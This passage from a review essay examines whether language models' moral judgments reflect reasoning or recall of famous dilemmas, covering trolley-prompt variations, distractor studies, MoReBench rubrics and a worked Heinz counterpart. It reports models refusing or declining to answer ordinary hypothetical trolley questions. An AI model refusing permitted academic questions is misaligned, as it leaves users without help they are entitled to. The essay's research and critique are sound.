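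In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt, with 100 runs per version. One version reversed the order of "Yes or No", another described the case instead of naming it, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model answered yes.

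| Model | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o also said yes to the trolley case in 99% of runs when asked whether the action was permissible. The jump from 14% to 99 or 100% counts against the explanation that the model depends on memorized wording, because the famous name drew fewer of the standard answers than a plain description did.

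Himmelreich attributes much of the change to refusals. With the original prompt, GPT-4o refused in 21% of runs, discussed the dilemma without choosing in another 48%, said yes in 14% and said no in 17%. Most of the rise to 100% therefore came from runs in which the model had given no verdict. o3-mini refused to answer the footbridge case in 86% of runs when the prompt named it, and never refused when the prompt described it. In Himmelreich's view, asking "Should I" sounds like a request for advice about killing someone and triggers the model's safety training.

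That explanation is incomplete. The described version still included the question "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered yes every time. The refusals evidently depended on both a bare name and a request for advice. Perhaps the name alone triggered commentary about how contested the problem is, but the experiment did not test this. Refusals also don't explain the whole change on the footbridge. When o3-mini gave a verdict on the named case, it answered no in 12 runs and yes in two, so the description may have changed its verdict as well as removing the refusals.

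Asking whether an act is permissible also changes the meaning of the question, since someone can think an act permissible without recommending it. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the footbridge dilemma fit that distinction. It answered yes in 92% of runs when asked whether pushing was permissible, and in 7% when asked whether the user should push. But the model also answered "yes" to a trolley prompt that had reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may mean little.

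GPT-4o's answers also changed when the wording stayed the same. Himmelreich gave the same version of the model the same trolley prompt on 5 March and 14 March 2026. It said yes in 30% of 1,000 runs on the first date and 14% of 100 runs on the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed safety filters that operate outside the model, but has no record of the code that might have shown this.

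A change in results after rewording therefore does not alone show memorization. A researcher who tested the original story one week and the reworded one the next could find a 16-point difference that the rewording did not cause. Alternating the versions within a single session would remove most of that risk, and reporting refusals separately would show whether the verdicts had changed.

### How much harmless edits change answers

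*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), a study from Saarland University, measured sensitivity to wording on a far larger set of dilemmas. It used crash scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine experiment, each with two groups of possible victims. The scenarios vary the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are humans or pets, and who was obeying the law.

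Oh and Demberg began by replicating an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which had reported moral preferences in several models. In that study's scenarios about group size, "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always chose "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer saving more lives. Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of 50,000 scenarios to remove this problem.

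They then gave four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 16 versions of the prompt, none of which changed who would die. Some versions swapped the labels or the order of the two cases. Others put bars or hash signs between sections, turned an instruction into a question, asked which case was better "for you", or told the model never to start with "I". The researchers tried each version with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and again with "(A)" and "(B)".

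| Model | Average answers changed, "Case" labels | Average answers changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Random guessing would change about half the answers. Llama 2 sometimes changed more than that because it tended to choose particular labels. It mostly chose "Case 1" with the original prompt, but always chose "(B)" when the prompt used letters and included an instruction not to start with "I", so almost 97% of its valid answers changed. Mistral had a similar bias, and swapping the contents of the two cases changed 78% of its answers.

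Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That seems right for Llama 2 7B on this task, since its choices mostly followed the labels. It is less clear for Llama 3.1 70B, which kept 84% of its answers on average while the labels stayed the same, and was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Requiring 16 identical answers is also severe, because one different answer counts as a failure. The models are unlikely to have memorized answers to the individual scenarios, which software had generated in bulk, but their answers still changed.

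*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found the same thing in larger models, using everyday dilemmas. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users asked whether they had behaved badly. The models were less likely to have trained on posts this recent. The researchers rewrote the posts and gave both versions to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the original conflict.

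Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hard to distinguish from noise, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13% of cases when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Some of those changes may not be mistakes, because switching from "I" to "the main person" arguably changes what a reader can infer about the narrator. Even so, if retelling the Heinz dilemma changed a quarter of the verdicts, the effect would be no larger than it is for ordinary Reddit posts.

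Verdicts on morally ambiguous posts changed most often. The Heinz dilemma is also ambiguous, so a model's verdict on it may be less stable than its verdict on a typical post, even if the model has memorized nothing about the dilemma. A test that rewords Heinz therefore needs to compare it with unfamiliar dilemmas that are about as ambiguous.

Researchers have retold the trolley problem in similar ways. *R.U.Psycho?* turns it into an airplane crash. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the choice between one death and five but varies the switching mechanism in 15 prompts and the people's identities in 16. Llama recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 answers, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. The experiment collected only one answer per prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of a new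 mechanism from ordinary variation between runs.

### Emotional context that should not matter

Adding irrelevant text is a stricter test than rewording in one respect, because the wording of the dilemma doesn't change. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, assembled 30 short passages and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers excluded extreme events, such as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse someone from a duty.

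They placed the passages before moral questions for GPT-4.1 and three small open-weight models. On 680 scenarios in which both options broke a moral rule, the passages changed the probability of choosing a given option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. On 687 scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose that option.

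Most of that 30-point fall probably came from adding a passage at all, rather than from its emotional content. Across the models, unpleasant passages lowered the figure by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. Emotion mattered more in a test where models judged other people's conduct. In that test, unpleasant passages raised Gemma 3 4B's likelihood of calling an act wrong by 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with a neutral one.

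GPT-4.1 consistently showed smaller effects, and Shaw and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger models. Neither telling models to ignore irrelevant context nor letting Qwen3-4B reason first reliably helped, although the researchers tested reasoning only on a small sample. In one case, the model reasoned that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and considered this in its answer.

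In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) made a smaller change, adding phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to the description of an act. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's rating of the act by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. People who rated the same kinds of situations showed no systematic shift. The human comparison is useful because researchers may be wrong to assume that a phrase is irrelevant. Remorse, for instance, could suggest that the narrator knows the act is wrong.

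Emotional edits can also change the facts by accident. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes variations that add vivid detail about the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve, which the researchers expected to make rule-breaking more likely. A Heinz version might describe his wife's pain. If the original says only that she is dying, adding that she is in agony gives Heinz another reason to act. The dilemma would then be different, and a changed answer could be sensible.

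### Altered versions of famous cases

Current models agree closely enough on the standard trolley problem to make altered versions informative. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models and prints answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three call pulling the lever permissible, give utilitarian reasons and rate their confidence at five out of five. If a changed fact removed the reason for pulling the lever, a model that still gave this answer would be easy to notice.

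The closest thing to such a test with a moral dilemma comes from medical ethics. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reports that researchers altered a classic case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. This is what we would expect if the models were recalling the original case, since the advice fits only that case.

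The same researchers altered a well-known riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be a boy's mother. Their version stated outright that the surgeon was his father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. That answer is hard to explain unless the models were recalling the original riddle. The transfusion result is slightly less clear, since a model might associate religious parents and transfusions with refusal without remembering any particular case. Giving the same models a little-known treatment dispute in which the family has consented would help separate those explanations.

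A similar test uses a probability puzzle, which has an undisputed answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows hides no prize, and the contestant wins more often by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version with rules changed so that the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

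That study also compared classic puzzles with versions that kept the mathematics but disguised the story. The models that did worst, including GLM 5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, answered without first reasoning step by step. Some stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise. A model could likewise recognise the Heinz dilemma in the story of the Chilean mechanic, so giving the same answer to a reworded dilemma does not rule out recall.

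Trolley cases with changed facts are common, but many of the changes don't settle which choice is right. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) uses variants in which the one person on the side track is the user's mother, or in which pulling the lever kills four people instead of five. A thoughtful person could pull the lever or refuse to in either case, so a model's verdict alone would not show whether it was recalling a memorized answer. Saying that the five people have already left the track would be a decisive change, because pulling the lever would then kill someone without saving anyone.

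When a change to a dilemma leaves room for disagreement, a model's reasons can be more informative than its verdict. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal exercise by a software vendor, five people have deliberately tied themselves to the main track and one person has tripped onto the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to do nothing, because the five had accepted the risk and the one was an innocent victim of an accident. Grok 4.20 pulled the lever, which is the standard answer to the original dilemma, but it acknowledged that the five had tied themselves there and argued that saving more lives still mattered more. Because Grok's reasons address the changed fact, its answer is poor evidence that it was reciting a memorized one. One poll is little evidence of how often either model would answer this way.

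There appears to be no published test of an altered Heinz dilemma, though the search was limited. The nearest substitute is the transfusion case, which also involves a life, a treatment and a refusal. The models that failed it might do better or worse on an altered Heinz dilemma.

### What an altered Heinz test would need

A test could use the version in which Heinz can afford the drug, together with a matched dilemma that has the same change. In the matched story, a woman might consider taking a neighbour's boat without permission to rescue her brother, although the harbour office will lend her one. The researcher would count how often a model recommends the theft in each story, and subtract:

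recitation effect = share recommending theft in altered Heinz − share recommending theft in altered matched story

Suppose a model tells Heinz to steal in 35% of runs and tells the woman to take the boat in 10%. Careless reading could explain 10 points of the Heinz figure, and the other 25 would suggest recitation. If the figures were 35% and 33%, the model would have a problem with reading or judgment that had little to do with Heinz's fame. Human participants should also answer both altered stories, in case the change is easier to notice in one.

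In existing benchmarks, changing one small detail can change the right answer. One set of items in the ETHICS benchmark, which Saim and Jiang used in part of their study, asks whether a woman is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The expectation is reasonable if it is their anniversary and unreasonable if she has cheated on him. Most of the sentence stays the same, so a model's answer has to depend on the reason. However, adding emotional phrases to such items led a model to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. An altered Heinz test would therefore need several wordings of each story, and a reworded Heinz with the same facts to measure how much wording alone changes the answers.

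A model could pass this test by using what it has learned about how answers are scored. If Heinz's wife refuses the drug in the altered story, for example, the model might produce a textbook stage 5 argument about her right to decide. Passing would then show that the model takes account of a clearly stated fact, which is less than a stage score is meant to measure.

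## Performance on unfamiliar dilemmas with unmarked moral features

Even in an altered Heinz dilemma, the morally relevant facts are easy to identify. The story is short, nearly every sentence bears on the theft, and the crucial fact is stated outright. In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves which facts matter morally. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this, mostly on less familiar cases. Their studies don't assign Kohlberg stages, but they test a skill that a stage score can miss.

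### People and models on 24 stories

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that compared people with six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o1. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Each respondent read a short story and imagined advising its main character. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and explained why each mattered. They then recommended an action and named any further information that could affect the decision.

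The first experiment in *Discerning What Matters* used 12 published stories, and the longer 2025 version of the paper includes their text. One is the Heinz dilemma, and two others are the stories about Monica and Rajesh that Tanmay and colleagues wrote in the format of the DIT. Most of the rest are everyday cases, such as whether a woman should drive for an hour to surprise her mother in a nursing home.

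Twenty-two people recruited online each responded to three stories, and the researchers picked the best human response to each story. Another 590 people, the assessors, then compared responses in pairs and said which was better on each of the five tasks.

The researchers used these choices to estimate a coefficient β for each model, with the human answers fixed at zero. The coefficient is the natural logarithm of the odds that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one. The probability of that preference is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β), which is 50% when β is 0 and about 41% when β is −0.35.

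No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. Four did significantly better at identifying the morally relevant features.

The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded wording and set the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one story, Ethan visits a house to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. He notices three thin children in threadbare clothes, signs of recent rain, a passing train and barking dogs. The story never mentions neglect. Ethan's boss tells him to keep what he saw to himself, and the respondent has to say what, if anything, Ethan should do next.

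The table gives the coefficients for identifying relevant features, with the chance of beating the human answer in brackets.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
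| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than people at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better than people at naming missing information. The weakness was therefore in noticing and weighing the features, and it was modest, since even Claude's answers won about two in five comparisons.

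The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, which assessors did not rate significantly above those of lay people on any task. Either the lay answers were as good, or the assessors, who were members of the public, could not recognise expertise. On average, 72 to 73% of the assessors who compared the same two answers agreed on which was better, only modestly above the 61 to 64% expected if groups of that size chose at random.

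### Why the drop is weak evidence of memorization

Kilov and colleagues suggest that the poorer results on the new stories highlight "the impact of training-data overlap and prior cueing". The experiments cannot show how much each contributed, because the two sets of stories differed in novelty, cues and irrelevant detail.

Memorization is a doubtful explanation for models' performance on most of the published stories. A model could have memorized a good answer to the Heinz dilemma, but the nursing home question has no standard answer to memorize. The study combines the results for all 12 stories, so it does not show whether models did especially well on Heinz.

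The new stories are also more familiar than they seem. In one, an unemployed software engineer with two children can take a job working on facial recognition that governments could use to track dissidents. If he refuses, a keener candidate will take it. The story closely follows the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 thought experiment about an unemployed chemist offered work on chemical weapons. A model that recognised the resemblance could have used the large literature on Williams's case.

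The loss of cues is at least as plausible a cause. Kilov and colleagues list five ways in which authors usually highlight the moral features of a story:

- They include only details with obvious moral importance.
- They use words such as "steal", "lie" and "save" that already carry a judgment.
- They present the case as a dilemma and end with a question about what to do.
- They leave out eye-catching details that don't matter.
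- They rely on readers to assume that anything mentioned must be relevant.

The new stories lack many of these cues. One describes a poor student in New York and the emergency doors that people open to let others ride the subway without paying. As printed, it ends with no description of the choice the student faces and no question about what he should do.

The supposed irrelevance of some details is also debatable. In another story, a woman must decide whether to keep her unconscious sister on a breathing machine, and one detail is that both sisters enjoyed windsurfing. That could be irrelevant, or it could be a clue to what kind of life the unconscious sister would want.

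The finding that the models did worse than lay people comes from a comparison that favored the humans. The researchers used each model's first answer but selected the best human one, preferring extensive and persuasive justifications. They did this in both experiments, so selection alone does not explain the reversal, but it could contribute if the human answers selected for the second experiment happened to be better than those for the first.

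Better human answers would lower every model's coefficient by about the same amount. DeepSeek's fell by 0.31 and Claude's by 0.49, so a stronger human batch could account for all of DeepSeek's fall and most of Claude's. The remaining 0.18 of Claude's fall would need another explanation, although it is close to what chance could produce.

GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also edited the new stories and may interpret its own phrasing more easily. Its answers did not fall significantly below the human answers, but neither did those of Llama 3.3, which had no part in the editing. Most assessors in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while most in the second lived in the United Kingdom.

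A follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested irrelevant detail by itself. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 cases, then added emotional passages, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. The additions often changed how many features the models listed, but the lists stayed similar enough in meaning to pass the researchers' threshold.

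This makes irrelevant detail a less likely cause of the earlier drop, at least for newer models. But the researchers selected cases with strong moral vocabulary, which the earlier experiment had tried to remove. Models may handle irrelevant detail well only when words such as "betrayed" mark what matters. The measure can also rate two long lists as similar even if one omits the decisive fact.

The emotional passages came from experiments by Shaw and colleagues. When models in those experiments judged Reddit posts, the passages changed the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 percentage points but did not significantly change the moral values that the models cited. A model may therefore list the same considerations with and without the passages and still reach a different verdict.

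### A four-cell experiment

Researchers could separate the effects of familiarity and cues by testing four kinds of story: published stories with their cues, published stories with the cues removed, new stories with cues, and new stories without them. The invented figures below show how often a model might beat the human answers under three explanations.

| Cause of the drop | Published, cues kept | Published, cues removed | New, cues kept | New, cues removed |
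|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of familiarity | 56% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Loss of cues | 56% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| Loss of both together | 56% | 56% | 56% | 44% |

The experiments in *Discerning What Matters* roughly correspond to the first and last columns of figures, which are identical in every row. Only the two middle columns distinguish the explanations. The average effect of familiarity is

familiarity effect = ½ × [(published, cues kept − new, cues kept) + (published, cues removed − new, cues removed)]

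This gives 12 points in the first row, 0 in the second and 6 in the third. In the third row, the whole effect comes from stories without cues, because a model can rely on either memory or wording and fails only when it has neither.

The published stories should be canonical dilemmas, because a model is unlikely to have memorized answers to obscure ones. Each new story should match a published one in the values at stake. The stories in all four cells should contain the same amount of irrelevant detail, unless the researchers vary that amount as a third factor and use eight cells. People, or a model that is not being tested, should edit the stories. One pool of respondents should answer all the stories, and one pool of assessors should judge the answers. The researchers should use the same rule to select human and model answers.

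Removing the cues from a famous story may also make it harder to recognise. If a model did badly on a version of the Heinz dilemma without loaded words, it might have missed the moral features or failed to recognise the story. Asking the model to identify the story's source in a separate conversation would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Scoring answers against philosophers' rubrics

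*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scored answers against rubrics, which list what a good answer should include or avoid, whereas public assessors can only say which of two answers they prefer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

In one dilemma, a Himalayan climbing team can collect valuable medical data if it continues, but its strongest climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer gains credit for weighing the research against Alex's wellbeing and for recognizing that illness in the strongest climber may be a warning for the others. It loses credit for recommending that the team leave Alex behind.

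Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something essential, to −3, for a severe error. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones:

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

The weights of negative criteria count as positive numbers in the score, so an answer that met a +3 criterion, missed a +2 and avoided a −3 would score 100 × (3 + 3) ÷ 8 = 75. A judge model decided whether each answer met each criterion. Its decisions matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

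The final answers of 14 models averaged 72.3, ranging from 63.4 to 77.6. Their thinking traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, averaged 55.0. Models did worst on the logic of combining considerations, where final answers scored 64.9%. For the thinking traces, the paper's table gives a logic score of 47.9%, while MINT Lab's overview gives 41.5%.

A score of 72 out of 100 is higher than the average for reasoning written by experts. To check the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues had two groups of experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, and the groups averaged 53 and 55. This suggests that a good answer can score far below 100, but it does not show that the models reasoned better than the experts, because the models' final answers were longer and so had more chances to meet a criterion.

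The results also allow a rough check for contamination. Many of the scenarios came from existing public datasets, and the researchers used a model to extend some of them with added complications. If the models had benefited from remembering the originals, they should have scored higher on those. But final answers averaged 69.7 on the originals and 74.1 on the extended versions. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from recall, because the extended stories gave models more to discuss and had their own rubrics.

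### Asking models to write the rubric

A model can omit a consideration that it would have mentioned if asked. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that such omissions explain much of the apparent weakness on MoReBench. Lazar also worked on the experiments with 24 stories, so their paper is partly a reply from within the same group of researchers.

Zhu and Lazar asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. A judge model then counted how many of the human criteria appeared in the model's rubric. The table compares the results on 100 cases with the scores for ordinary open answers.

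| Model | Score for its open answers | Human criteria captured in its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

If the rubric-writing scores are right, the models know considerably more than their open answers show. People writing advice also leave out points that seem minor, so an omission is poor evidence that a model is unaware of a point. Zhu and Lazar's rubric prompt asked for at least 20 criteria, which encouraged models to be exhaustive.

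However, the gap reflects a change in the judge's question as well as the change in elicitation. For open answers, the judge decided whether the response met the criterion. For rubrics, it decided whether any item expressed "the same underlying evaluative point", even if the item described a failure or a bad outcome. The second test is often easier to pass, because a rubric item only has to mention weighing the legal risks, while an open answer has to weigh them. Asking models for an open answer that covers at least 20 considerations, and scoring it with the judge's original question, would isolate the effect of the prompt.

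The small models' results also call for caution. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Even small models may be able to identify most of what the philosophers wrote down, but many of the criteria could apply to almost any dilemma, such as stating a clear conclusion or considering everyone affected, and a generic list would capture those too. Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would show how much of the 80 to 90% comes from generic items, but the paper reports no such control.

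Zhu and Lazar also argue that the human criteria were too demanding. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. An answer meets the human criterion if it "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane place for the dog. It meets a model's criterion if it considers the dog's welfare and whether dormitory or campus life suits the dog. The same answer failed the first and passed the second. Across 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%.

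Under MoReBench's instructions, experts were to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of their criteria did not fit this description. After models rewrote them, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the originals were certainly too narrow, but the rewriting also removed specific insights. One original criterion gives credit for describing the bad precedent a patient might set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires only some discussion of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating, which almost any relevant answer would include. In a check on five models, answers met roughly 95% of the rewritten criteria, so those criteria can hardly separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

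Because the dilemmas and rubrics in this comparison are public, recent models may have trained on them. This could explain part of the lead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the rubrics appeared in October 2025, but not the results of the four small models, which were released earlier. Chiu and colleagues kept 500 cases private for this reason, and repeating the rubric-writing test on those would show whether training on the public cases contributed to the lead.

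Writing a perfect rubric would not show that a model applies what it knows. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters. This problem is worse for tests of moral development, because writing a rubric itself uses knowledge of how answers are scored.

### Reconstructing arguments with and without the text

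*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) also tests how much low scores depend on the form of the task. It used arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories. Models were given the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. They usually also saw the passage that the argument came from.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a correct claim or adds a wrong one. Scores were low partly because models listed too many claims. When the researchers told them how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models improved by similar amounts. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models.

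Kierans and colleagues reasonably conclude that much of the low performance came from format and framing. But telling a model that an argument has exactly three premises also removes the need to judge how many claims the argument depends on, a skill similar to the one the new stories in *Discerning What Matters* were meant to test. When every model received the same clearer instructions, the average score rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to say whether either figure is low.

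When models had to find an argument's conclusion, removing the source passage barely lowered their scores and often raised them. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.54 to 0.68 in one version of the task. The researchers infer that the models already knew these well-known arguments.

A simpler explanation is that the models worked out the conclusions from the premises, which they still had. In one argument, the premises are that it is rational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure, because friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. A careful reader could infer this conclusion without having heard of the machine. Repeating the test with newly written arguments of the same form would show how much the models had relied on memory.

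## Writing dilemmas that a model has not seen

The obvious way to prevent recall is to use new dilemmas, but a newly worded dilemma can still match an old one in every other respect. The main ways of producing unseen dilemmas protect against different problems.

| Method | What it secures | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write stories and keep them private | No published copy for a model to train on | The plot may be familiar, and testing a company's model reveals the story to the company |
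| Matched dilemma | The same conflict of values as a known story | A model may recognise the conflict |
| Causal template | Known differences between versions of a story | The model that fills in the template may use familiar material |
| Real cases, rewritten and filtered | Realistic detail, often with people's judgments attached | The filter leaves an unusual selection |
| Items generated during the test | Wording that did not exist before | Quality and difficulty are hard to check |

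### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models give appropriate moral answers for morally relevant reasons. They call one obstacle the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments. New stories help prevent a model from relying on remembered answers, but it may still imitate a tone it learned in training.

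Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked on the roadmap. According to the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), the roadmap calls for adversarial questions, which models have not seen before and can't answer well by guessing what people want to hear. In one example, a man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child, which would make the man the half-brother of the child he raises. This sounds like incest, which most writing condemns, but many of the usual objections to incest don't apply to a donation through a clinic.

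Teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, give two versions of the case, both about a husband who does not know he is infertile. In one, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. A model that condemned both would probably be reacting to the family relationship. A model that condemned only the secret arrangement would be doing better, but it would be unclear whether it was reacting to the sex, the secrecy or the pressure. A third version, in which the clinic handles the donation and nobody tells the husband, would show whether deception alone changes the answer.

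Haas and colleagues want researchers to vary every test question this way, changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. The answer should change only with the details that matter. May gives the example that lying to a spouse is usually acceptable when it is part of a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues also want the format varied, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

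The sperm-donation case has appeared in a prominent journal and in course materials, so researchers can no longer safely assume that a model has not seen it. They can still use the same method to write new cases. But a case this odd has no famous counterpart, so researchers need a dilemma matched to Heinz to test whether a model does better on Heinz than on an equivalent story.

### A counterpart for Heinz

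A matched dilemma for Heinz has to keep the conflict between a life and the law that protects property. A researcher could build one in six steps:

1. List the facts that people's reasons depend on. The standard arguments reveal them. An appeal to a husband's duty needs a marriage, and the worry that other patients may need the drug needs a limited supply.
2. Replace the danger, the remedy, the owner's trade and the place.
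3. Check that every standard argument, for and against the theft, still has an equivalent.
4. Change the numbers and the order of events, so that the new text does not follow the old one sentence by sentence.
5. Ask readers what the conflict is, and what they assumed that the story does not state.
6. Search open training data for the plot, and ask a model in a separate conversation which known story it resembles. The researcher should run that model locally, so that the check does not expose the story.

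The first four steps might produce this:

> Anton spent six years developing a balloon that can detect a mobile phone in mountains with no signal. Each balloon works once, costs him €900 to make and sells for €7,000. One winter, Marta's husband, a vet, does not return from a visit to a remote farm. He could survive for about ten days. The rescue service finds nothing and thinks one of Anton's balloons might locate him, but it has no money to buy one. Marta asks everyone she knows and raises €4,000. Anton will not accept that or wait for the rest, because he invented the balloon and means to profit from it. Marta breaks into his workshop and takes one. Should she have done that?

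| What stays the same | In the Heinz story | In the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A husband or wife is likely to die | A wife has cancer | A husband is lost in winter |
| One remedy might work | A radium drug | A search balloon |
| The owner created it and charges far more than it costs | $200 for the radium, $2,000 for a dose | €900 to make, €7,000 to buy |
| Using it leaves less for others | A dose treats one patient | A balloon works once |
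| Lawful means have failed | Half the money, no discount, no credit | Just over half the money, no discount, no credit |
| The act breaks the law and wrongs the owner | Burglary of a drugstore | Burglary of a workshop |

Small details can make the new dilemma differ from the original in ways that matter. If the rescuers needed a digital map instead of a balloon, Marta could copy it without depriving anyone else, and the argument about other people's needs would disappear. If her husband were a mountaineer, someone could say that he had chosen the risk, which nobody would say of the woman with cancer in the original. Even the finished story differs in some ways, since the balloon might find a man who is already dead, and readers may wonder why the state doesn't pay. To learn whether the two stories are equally hard, researchers would have to compare people's answers to both.

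A model may also recognise Heinz in Marta's story, because it keeps the defining elements of an inventor, an unaffordable price and a desperate spouse. Closer matches are easier to recognise, so a researcher could write several counterparts that vary in how much they resemble Heinz. A theft of food to save a starving family would be close, and Kasat and colleagues used a stolen-food dilemma alongside Heinz, although theirs is a classic too. A story about a clerk who leaks a confidential file to save a stranger's life would be much less similar. If a model's score fell steadily as the stories became less like Heinz and people's scores didn't, recall would be a good explanation. Marta's story is now in print, so it can illustrate the method but can't serve as a test item.

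### How new datasets inherit old stories

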